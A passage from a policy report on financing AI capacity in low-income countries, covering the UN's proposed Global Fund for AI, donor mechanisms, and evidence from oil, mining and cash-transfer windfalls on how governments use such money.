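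But donors can give money before anyone earns a windfall, whereas the Windfall Clause would pay Country L very little in the small case. Donors can also give more to the poorest countries, as the Global Fund for AI proposed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres would.

### What the fund would pay for

The United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966, 2025) sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity. The poorest countries need grants because investors see too little chance of a return.

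| Tier | What a typical country has | Finance that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable power and internet, little data or compute, usually no national AI strategy | Grants, aid and the government's own revenue |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic compute in universities or ministries, and early trials in health, schools or farming | Mostly the same |
| 2, "AI ready" | A national data centre or similar, and some start-ups | Development bank loans mixed with grants and private money |
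| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use of AI, stable power and access to advanced cloud services | More private money |
| 4, "AI developers" | The ability to train large models | Private shares and loans |

Country L would probably be in tier 0 and Country M in tier 2. To leave tier 0, a country needs a national strategy and some compute, data, skilled people and existing models it can adapt. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no AI strategy.

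The United Nations suggested an initial $1–3 billion, which could move an unspecified number of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. It did not estimate the total cost worldwide, but it expects the minimum capacity to cost roughly the same everywhere. An equal split among the 92 countries that the UN classes as least developed, landlocked or small island states would give each about $11 million from a $1 billion fund, or about $33 million from a $3 billion fund.

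Country L would get $11 million a year if $33 million were spread over three years, enough for the cloud vouchers, engineers and local-language data suggested earlier. An island state of 100,000 people would get the same total, or $326 a person, while Country M might get nothing.

If the fund instead divided $3 billion equally among the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, each person's share would be 44 cents. Each country would receive a single payment, which would be $13 million for Country L and $44 million for Country M.

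### Ways to raise and spend the money

Governments and foundations would provide most of the money. The United Nations also suggests that large technology companies could donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of their transactions. If every AI company donated that share of all its sales, the fund would receive $50–250 million a year in the small case and $1–5 billion in the large one. The proposal is modelled on the airline ticket levy for Unitaid, which has raised over $2.5 billion. Passengers have to pay that levy, but a company could leave the AI scheme at any time, for example because a rival refused to join. Cryptocurrency exchanges could make similar donations.

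Bonds would let the fund spend donors' pledges before the donors pay them. The vaccine alliance Gavi nearly doubled its funding in its first five years of using such bonds. Donor governments sign binding pledges for 10–20 years, the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, and the donors' later payments go to the bondholders. If donors pledged $300 million a year for ten years and investors wanted 4% interest, the fund could raise about $2.4 billion at once, and about $570 million of the donors' $3 billion would go to interest.

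Bonds suit vaccines better than chips. A child vaccinated this year may be protected for life, but donors would still be paying for GPUs six years after most of them had become obsolete. Bonds would make more sense for power lines, buildings or training.

Creditors could also cancel a country's debt if it spent the same amount on AI. Suppose Country L owes a foreign government $20 million this year and agrees to spend it on AI training instead. Its budget is no better off, because it still spends $20 million. The country saves scarce dollars if it uses the money to pay local teachers, but not if it buys imported chips.

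Development banks could add loans to the fund's grants. Once a country has some capacity, donors could take on part of the risk for private investors in local AI companies, or buy local banks' AI loans so the banks can lend again. Neither of these two options would do much for Country L now.

The Global Fund for AI could pay countries in stages as they met targets, like the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. Targets discourage waste, but a government that trained 200 engineers instead of 500 because of power cuts might lose the money it needed to train the rest.

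Two further proposals need less cash. A coordination platform would help donors avoid paying for the same project twice, and a matching service would pass on donated computing time, data and training. The United Nations suggests that companies could provide services cheaply "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools", so some of these donations would also be marketing. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* warns that any voluntary AI fund needs protection against conflicts of interest. For example, a cloud company that donated $50 million could recover most of it if the fund then bought computing time from that company.

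### From recommendation to target

The fund began as a recommendation by the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts Guterres had appointed. In September 2024 the group found no existing global fund large enough to "put a floor under the AI divide". That month, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they asked Guterres for "voluntary financing options" but did not create a fund. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page, which tracks that request, lists only one milestone, the delivery of his report, and marks it as completed.

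Governments have responded more readily with meetings and networks than with money. In September 2025, Saudi Arabia and Kenya used the report to promote a network of AI training centres, according to Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*. In a UN review of digital policy that December, developing countries sought stronger commitments on AI capacity, while the European Union and others preferred to keep to existing processes. Global Partners Digital (2025) reported that the final text largely kept to existing processes and invited the UN's telecommunications agency to set up an internal task force on gaps in digital finance.

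Guterres announced a target of $3 billion, the top of the range in the 2025 report, at the summit in New Delhi on 18 February 2026 (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. In its latest quarter, Nvidia took in that much revenue in less than two and a half days.

In July, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called on governments to establish the "proposed" fund (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026*, 2026). The fund was still a proposal on 23 November, according to allAfrica, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. No pledge or payment to the fund had become public by early December 2026.

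The UN's experience with a smaller appeal is not encouraging. Its Digital Cooperation Fund, which pays for work on AI governance and digital public services, attracted $8.6 million in commitments between November 2023 and March 2026, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). Donors included Germany, Saudi Arabia and the Gates Foundation. Guterres's target is about 350 times as large.

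The United States opposes a larger UN role in AI, though no government has publicly led a campaign against the AI fund itself. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In February the General Assembly had voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, as the South Centre noted, and the United States was one of the two against. The United States cannot block the fund, because it is voluntary, but most of the companies that could easily pay for it are American and may not want to annoy their government.

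Even $3 billion would not buy much hardware. The 100-megawatt AI centre in the earlier example would cost $3.5 billion. The South Centre argues that the fund could help with the high cost of data centres, which it says can cost 10–20% more per megawatt in Africa than the world average.

### Oxford's advice on financing

*Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, matches finance to three stages of development. It treats data, algorithms and compute as a set, because a country with only one of them cannot do much with it.

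| Stage | Data | Algorithms | Compute | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Collect and organise it | Basic research | First computing access, national data centres | Government loans and grants for technical help |
| Enhancement | Improve its quality | Turn research into prototypes | Make data centres more efficient | Public and private money combined, or payment for results |
| Integration | Link separate systems | Sell products | Expand and specialise | Venture capital, commercial loans, public-private partnerships |

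For the poorest countries, the United Nations recommends starting with a little local compute and foreign cloud services, paid for by grants or the government's own revenue, while Velasco and colleagues include national data centres and loans in the first stage. The UN's approach looks safer for Country L, because a 20-year loan for GPUs that last four years would leave it repaying the debt long after it had scrapped the machines.

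Velasco and colleagues compared nine existing funds in health, climate and other fields to find out how to run an AI fund. They recommend that proposals be reviewed independently and that no donor have more than 20% of the votes. They also recommend that donors renew their funding every three to five years and that the fund hold enough cash for a year's planned spending. If the fund spent $3 billion over three years, that reserve would be $1 billion, which is a lot to leave unspent while countries wait.

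Each country would write its own investment case, covering all three parts of AI, and receive a first payment after the review, usually to cover 12 months. Further money would depend on results. The Global Financing Facility, one of the nine funds, already uses such investment cases. Since 2015 it has combined small grants for the health of women and children with much larger World Bank loans. A little donor money can therefore influence a large budget, but the government has to repay the loans.

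The Adaptation Fund, also among the nine, helps poorer countries cope with climate change. It was entitled to 2% of the carbon credits from projects under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. But the price of those credits fell from more than €20 in 2008 to less than €1 by the end of 2012, and the fund came to depend on donations instead. In 2023 it asked for $300 million and received pledges of about $190 million. A share of AI revenue would be just as exposed to a fall in AI prices. The Adaptation Fund has done better at giving recipients control, since national institutions can apply for its money directly and developing countries hold most of the seats on its board.

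Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied which kinds of finance build AI capacity in poor countries, so they base their rules on analogy. They also suggest a fund's design may matter more than its size. That may be true of funds that already have billions of dollars, but the AI fund's immediate problem is that it has no money.

### Other donors and what they want

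China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). At a conference in Shanghai that month, Guterres warned that AI could widen global inequality without international cooperation (Global Issues, 2026, *Guterres*). It is unclear how much money the new organisation has, what its members must pay, or what terms they must accept. China would probably gain diplomatic support and customers for its technology. The value of membership to Country L depends on whether it brings cash and computing time the country can use freely, or only access to Chinese products.

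Development banks expect to get most of their money back. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are starting their AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries and aim to mobilise at least $1 billion. Money "mobilised" usually includes loans and private investment as well as grants, so the total is a poor guide to how much of it is grants.

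Suppose Country L borrows $100 million from a bank over 20 years at 2% interest, when its usual rate is 9%. It repays about $6.1 million a year. Discounted at 9%, those payments are worth $56 million today, so the gift is worth $44 million, though the bank would announce $100 million. Banks also attach rules on purchasing and environmental damage, which can protect the public but slow a project down.

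Foundations don't ask for repayment, but they choose what their money is for. The Gates Foundation and Rwanda announced $7.5 million for a centre to spread AI tools in health, farming and education. That is about 54 cents per Rwandan, slightly more than the Global Fund for AI would provide per person if it divided its money equally. Governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI in Paris in 2025 with $400 million. It pays for datasets and open-source tools that anyone can use. Country L could benefit without applying for a grant, but foreign companies could use the same tools for free.

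Companies announce the largest sums, mostly to build a market for their own services. Velasco and colleagues list Microsoft investments of $1.7 billion in Indonesia, $1.3 billion in Mexico and $300 million in South Africa, and $37 million from Google to support AI across Africa. Microsoft's money pays largely for cloud infrastructure that the company will own and charge people to use.

El Salvador got a free service instead. Its vice president, Félix Ulloa, told the UN's July 2026 meeting in Geneva that an agreement with Elon Musk gave every public-school pupil a free AI tutor from xAI, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026). He didn't mention a price or any conditions. As with the free plans in India, the company could gain future customers and data, so the contract should say what happens to the pupils' data and what the tutor will cost when the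 free period ends. El Salvador also handed out more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets, and Ulloa said that in mountain areas with poor internet, some pupils used them to play solitaire.

Political changes can also end company programmes. In September 2024 the US State Department launched a partnership with eight companies, including Amazon, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, to widen access to AI abroad (Tech.co's *Tech Giants Join US Government to Close AI Access Gap*). The administration that launched it left office four months later.

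### Competing for a shrinking aid budget

An AI fund would have to compete with other causes for shrinking aid budgets. Aid from rich countries fell by about 7% in 2024, to roughly $212 billion, and the OECD then projected a further fall of 9–17% for 2025. In November 2025 the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria asked donors for $18 billion and received pledges of $11.3 billion, even though, unlike the AI fund, it had more than 20 years of results to show them.

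If Country L receives $2 billion a year in aid, a 9% cut costs it $180 million a year. The AI fund's $11 million a year would replace about 6% of that loss. If donors took the $11 million out of their health budgets, Country L would receive no extra money and would have fewer medicines.

The United Nations replies that cutting investment in AI now would be short-sighted, because AI will affect growth and public services for decades. This is a good argument for spending some aid on AI, but not necessarily through a separate fund. The Rori maths tutor cost $5 per pupil in Ghana. At that price, $11 million would pay for tutoring for 2.2 million children a year, and an education ministry could buy it through an ordinary school grant. A separate fund is more useful for things that no single ministry would buy, such as compute for researchers or recordings in the country's languages.

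## What governments do with windfall money

Taxes on AI, dividends from shares and donors' grants all bring money to a government, which may or may not use it to improve services or raise incomes. AI has not yet brought any poor country enough money to test this, but oil and mining have. The best evidence comes from comparing local governments within one country, where geography gave some far more money than their neighbours.

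### Oil money in Brazil

Brazil's state-controlled oil company, Petrobras, pays royalties to coastal municipalities according to how their boundaries align with offshore oilfields. The rigs are far from shore and hire few local people, so the oil affects a town mainly through its government's budget. Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, compared 31 coastal areas that had only offshore oil with 156 that had none. In 1970, before nearly all the discoveries, the two groups looked similar after adjusting for geography.

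The municipalities reported spending 18 centavos of each extra real of oil revenue on housing and urban development, 14 on education, 13 on transport and 10 on health. But Caselli and Michaels found few resulting improvements. Housing, water supply and sewerage were no better than elsewhere, and there were, if anything, fewer paved roads. Average household income did not rise measurably. The poorest fifth gained about 10 centavos for each extra real of revenue per person, whereas dividing the money equally would have given everyone a full real.

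The Brazilian municipalities reported spending most of the money, so prudent saving of a temporary windfall does not explain the lack of new clinics. Caselli and Michaels suspect that mayors used much of it to enrich themselves and buy political support. In 2008 investigators accused senior officials in Campos dos Goytacazes, the largest oil producer, of diverting $140 million. The evidence of theft is circumstantial. The two areas with the most oil strongly influence the results, but the main findings hold in a larger sample that includes onshore producers.

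Bigger discoveries after 2000 did not lead to better services either. Katovich's *Winning and Losing the Resource Lottery* found that ten years after a successful discovery, a municipality's revenue per person was 88% higher than in places where exploratory drilling made no major discovery. It spent 37% more per person on education and 42% more on health, but its public services got worse relative to theirs.

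### Mining money in Peru

Peru had better results. Since 2005 its government has passed half of the tax revenue from mines, gas and oil to regional and local governments, including many districts with no mines. Between 2006 and 2018 this money made up over 20% of the typical municipality's budget. *Resource Windfalls, Public Expenditures and Local Economies* (Bancalari and Rud, 2024) studied about 1,600 municipalities, leaving out those with mines or wells so that jobs in the industry would not distort the results.

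Municipalities spent about 80 cents of each dollar on investment, hired low-skilled workers for the projects and bought from local businesses. When local spending rose 2.7-fold, people were 6.3 percentage points more likely to have a job, and the share of rural people in poverty fell by 11 points. An 80% increase, which is closer to the usual difference between municipalities, would imply a rise of about 4 points in employment and a fall of about 7 points in rural poverty.

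Peru's rules probably helped. Municipalities had to spend the money on public investment and could carry unspent money into later years, so they did not have to rush projects during a boom.

But the same rules did not work everywhere. *Commodity Booms, Local State Capacity, and Development* (Murillo and Sardon, 2024) compares Peruvian districts that collected about $26 a person in local tax before the mining boom that began in 2004 with districts that collected about $1. Both groups received similar transfers during the boom. In the districts that had collected more tax, household incomes rose and more roads and sewers were built. In the others, incomes stagnated or fell, and protests increased by about half.

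Districts that collect more tax may differ in other ways, and the result weakens when the comparison covers only the districts that received the most money. It is also hard to reconcile with Bancalari and Rud's finding that poor rural areas gained most. The two findings may differ because Murillo and Sardon included mining districts, where people may protest about the mine as well as the money.

### Why windfalls can do harm

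Country-level studies disagree about whether natural wealth slows growth, an effect known as the "resource curse". Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2016), in *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, reviewed 43 studies containing 605 estimates. About 40% of papers found that resources harmed growth, 40% found no effect and 20% found a benefit. The review found weak support for the curse after allowing for journals' preference for striking results. *The Paradox of Plenty*, which covers 69 studies, found a mild curse in developing countries only. Badeeb, Lean and Clark (2017), in *The evolution of the natural resource curse thesis*, still consider the evidence of harm convincing. A poor country should therefore treat the curse as a risk it can reduce.

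One cause of the resource curse is the exchange rate. Suppose a factory in Country L sells shirts abroad for $5 each and spends 460 shillings locally to make each one. At 100 shillings to the dollar, it earns a profit of 40 shillings per shirt. If the government sells $1.4 billion of windfall dollars to pay teachers in shillings, the shilling may strengthen to 90 per dollar, and the factory would then receive 450 shillings per shirt and lose 10. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011), a survey, lists this loss of industry among the main explanations for the curse and notes that it may be worse in volatile countries with weak institutions. AI could already be hurting the same exporters. Spending the dollars on imports such as medicines or solar panels would avoid most of the effect.

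Revenue that fluctuates or never arrives causes different problems. Katovich identified 48 Brazilian municipalities affected by announcements of offshore discoveries between 2000 and 2017. Only 18 received at least half of the oil revenue they could have expected by 2017. Ten years after the announcement, the disappointed municipalities had 45% less total revenue per person than the comparison group and had cut investment by 76%. Less-educated candidates also entered local politics after the announcements. AI companies' pledges could raise similar hopes, so a finance ministry should not budget for a windfall it has no right to demand.

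Governments may also answer less to their people when the money comes from elsewhere. Clase's *The “Resource Curse”* (2026) quotes the Princeton researcher Nusrat Molla, who says that each 1% of GDP earned from resources goes with a fall in tax revenue of 0.2% of GDP. If AI money had the same effect, Country L would collect $280 million a year less in other taxes after a $1.4 billion windfall. The link is a correlation across countries, but Castaneda found the same pattern after Colombia changed its rules for sharing royalties. Municipalities that gained royalties collected less tax and ended up with no more money overall, while those that lost royalties collected more tax.

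Residents cannot object to losing money they do not know about. In a 2004 survey in the Brazilian municipality of Campos dos Goytacazes, 66% of respondents underestimated the municipality's monthly oil income. In CentrePiece (2009), a magazine of the London School of Economics, Caselli and Michaels suggested that oil royalties are easier to steal than other revenue. They warned that publishing accounts may not be enough, since the Brazilian accounts looked fine. Auditors also have to check that the classrooms and other projects listed in the accounts exist.

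### How AI income compares with oil income

Some AI income would resemble oil income. Payments under the Windfall Clause would come from a few foreign companies, in dollars, and cost local voters nothing. VAT on chatbots is closer to an ordinary tax, because residents pay most of it, in their own currency, and have a reason to ask where it goes. Voters are therefore least likely to watch the taxes that take the most from foreign companies' profits.

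The instruments also differ in how steady their revenue is. Suppose that, in the large case, rising chip and power costs cut AI companies' profit margin from 30% to 15% while sales stay at $10 trillion.

| Yearly income for Country M, large case | At a 30% margin | At a 15% margin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT at 16% | $3.2 billion | $3.2 billion | None |
| Digital services tax at 3% | $600 million | $600 million | None |
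| 2% world royalty, shared by population | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion | None |
| Part of AI profits from shares worth 5% of GDP | $400 million | $200 million | −50% |
| Full profit tax at 25% | $1.5 billion | $750 million | −50% |
| Amount A | $250 million | $63 million | −75% |
| Windfall Clause, one dominant company | $4.5 billion | $0.9 billion | −81% |

Income from the Windfall Clause falls fastest because the highest rates apply only to the top slice of profit. Revenue from taxes on sales is steady in this example but would fall by half if competition halved prices and AI use did not grow. Mineral royalties move with world prices, while revenue from a levy per kilowatt-hour on a data centre changes little as long as the centre keeps running.

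Benefits in kind may never pass through the budget. Officials can't steal the advice a farmer gets from a free chatbot. Cloud credits in a named researcher's account are also hard to steal, though officials can favour their friends when they choose the researchers. Buying GPUs or building a data centre is riskier because money can be stolen through the contracts. Caselli and Michaels suggest that mayors could have recycled oil money through fake procurement contracts. Few people in Country L could judge whether $32 million was a fair price for 790 GPUs.

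### Paying every resident

A government can give the money directly to residents. The US state of Alaska does this with part of the income from its Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and was worth about $83 billion in September 2025. That year's dividend was $1,000 for each of more than 600,000 people and cost $685.3 million, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

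Politicians still decide the size of the dividend. The state may withdraw 5% of the fund's average value over five years, according to Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska Celebrates the Permanent Fund's First 50 Years* (2026). That is roughly $4 billion a year. The 2025 dividend used about a sixth of it, and most of the rest pays for public services. The governor proposed a 2025 dividend of about $3,900 a person, but lawmakers chose $1,000, the smallest in the state's history after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years. In 2026, another election year, residents got $1,200, including a $200 energy payment (Alaska Permanent Fund Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026)).

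Alaska's averaging method is useful even for a fund that pays no dividend. If Country L had a $1.5 billion fund and share prices halved, spending 5% of the fund's current value would cut its income from $75 million to $37.5 million. Spending 5% of the fund's average value over five years would limit the first year's cut to $7.5 million, giving ministries time to adjust.

A dividend makes sense only if each person's share is large enough to be worth sending out. The Windfall Clause would yield only 4 cents a person in the small case, so Country L would do better to buy something that everyone can share, such as recordings in its languages. The $45 a person from one dominant company in the large case would justify a dividend.

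Residents would notice if a $45 payment failed to arrive, which makes theft harder. The government could tax some of the money back. If people spent all of it on goods that carry 16% VAT, about $190 million of the $1.4 billion would return to the treasury. The actual amount would be lower because many people buy from unregistered traders. But people cannot buy a power line or train a doctor with $45 each, so a government that paid out everything would need another way to fund power lines and medical training.

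### Cash trials in Kenya

In a trial across 653 Kenyan villages, the charity GiveDirectly gave more than 10,500 poor households much larger, one-time payments of about $1,000 each. The money amounted to over 15% of the local economy's yearly output. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) found that recipients spent more and owned more, and that households that received nothing also gained because recipients bought from local businesses. Each dollar given raised local income by about $2.50, while prices barely rose.

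A national payment might not work as well. The trial covered only a small part of Kenya, so it could not show whether a large inflow of dollars would strengthen the currency. If everyone in a country received money at once, businesses might also run out of spare capacity and raise prices instead of selling more.

*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of spreading payments over time. The study covered 14,474 households in 295 villages, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*. In one group of villages, every adult received $22.50 a month with a promise of 12 years of payments. In a second group, adults received the same monthly amount for two years, and in a third they received $500 at once. The remaining villages received nothing.

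After two years, all three groups had received roughly the same amount. In the villages promised 12 years of payments, people opened more businesses and earned more from them. They did not work less overall, but many moved from paid jobs to self-employment. Lump sums worked as well or better, while the two-year payments had noticeably smaller effects. This is probably because starting a business takes a large sum up front, which is hard to save or borrow on small, temporary payments. Prices in nearby markets showed no clear change, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

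Paul Niehaus, who worked on both studies, co-founded GiveDirectly, as Egger and colleagues disclose. The basic income results cover only the first two years of a 12-year programme.

These trials suggest that occasional larger payments would suit Country L better than small monthly ones, especially if the AI income might not last. If half of Country L's people are adults, a basic income of $22.50 a month for each adult would cost about $4 billion a year, or two thirds of the government's budget. The $1.4 billion windfall would cover only about a third of the cost.

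### What a small tax office can manage

Low-income countries collect roughly 14% of GDP in tax, compared with about 34% in OECD countries. At 14%, Country L would collect $4.2 billion a year, or $140 a person. Its tax office has few specialists, and the more time they spend on AI companies, the less they have for local landlords or mining firms.

Taxes and payments that need little information are easier to administer. To charge VAT or a tax on gross sales, officials need to register a few dozen foreign sellers and check what customers paid. To tax profits under Article 12B, they may have to check a company's worldwide margin on digital services. Ten specialists at $50,000 a year would cost $500,000, more than the $400,000 that Amount A would bring Country L in the small case. Equal payments to residents are also simpler than aid for the poor, because officials need a list of residents but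 no proof of income. They still have to remove duplicates and dead people from the list. If 5% of the names were false, thieves could take $70 million of a $1.4 billion payout.

Customers may pay most of a simple tax on gross sales, and foreign companies very little. Relying on simple taxes can also become a reason never to improve the tax office. In Peru, the districts that collected little tax before the boom still collected little after it. Murillo and Sardon think building government capacity may be especially worthwhile where windfalls are large. If Country L spent 1% of a $1.4 billion windfall on tax collection, it could hire 1,400 officers at $10,000 a year. They would bring in twice their cost if they raised tax revenue by 0.1% of GDP.
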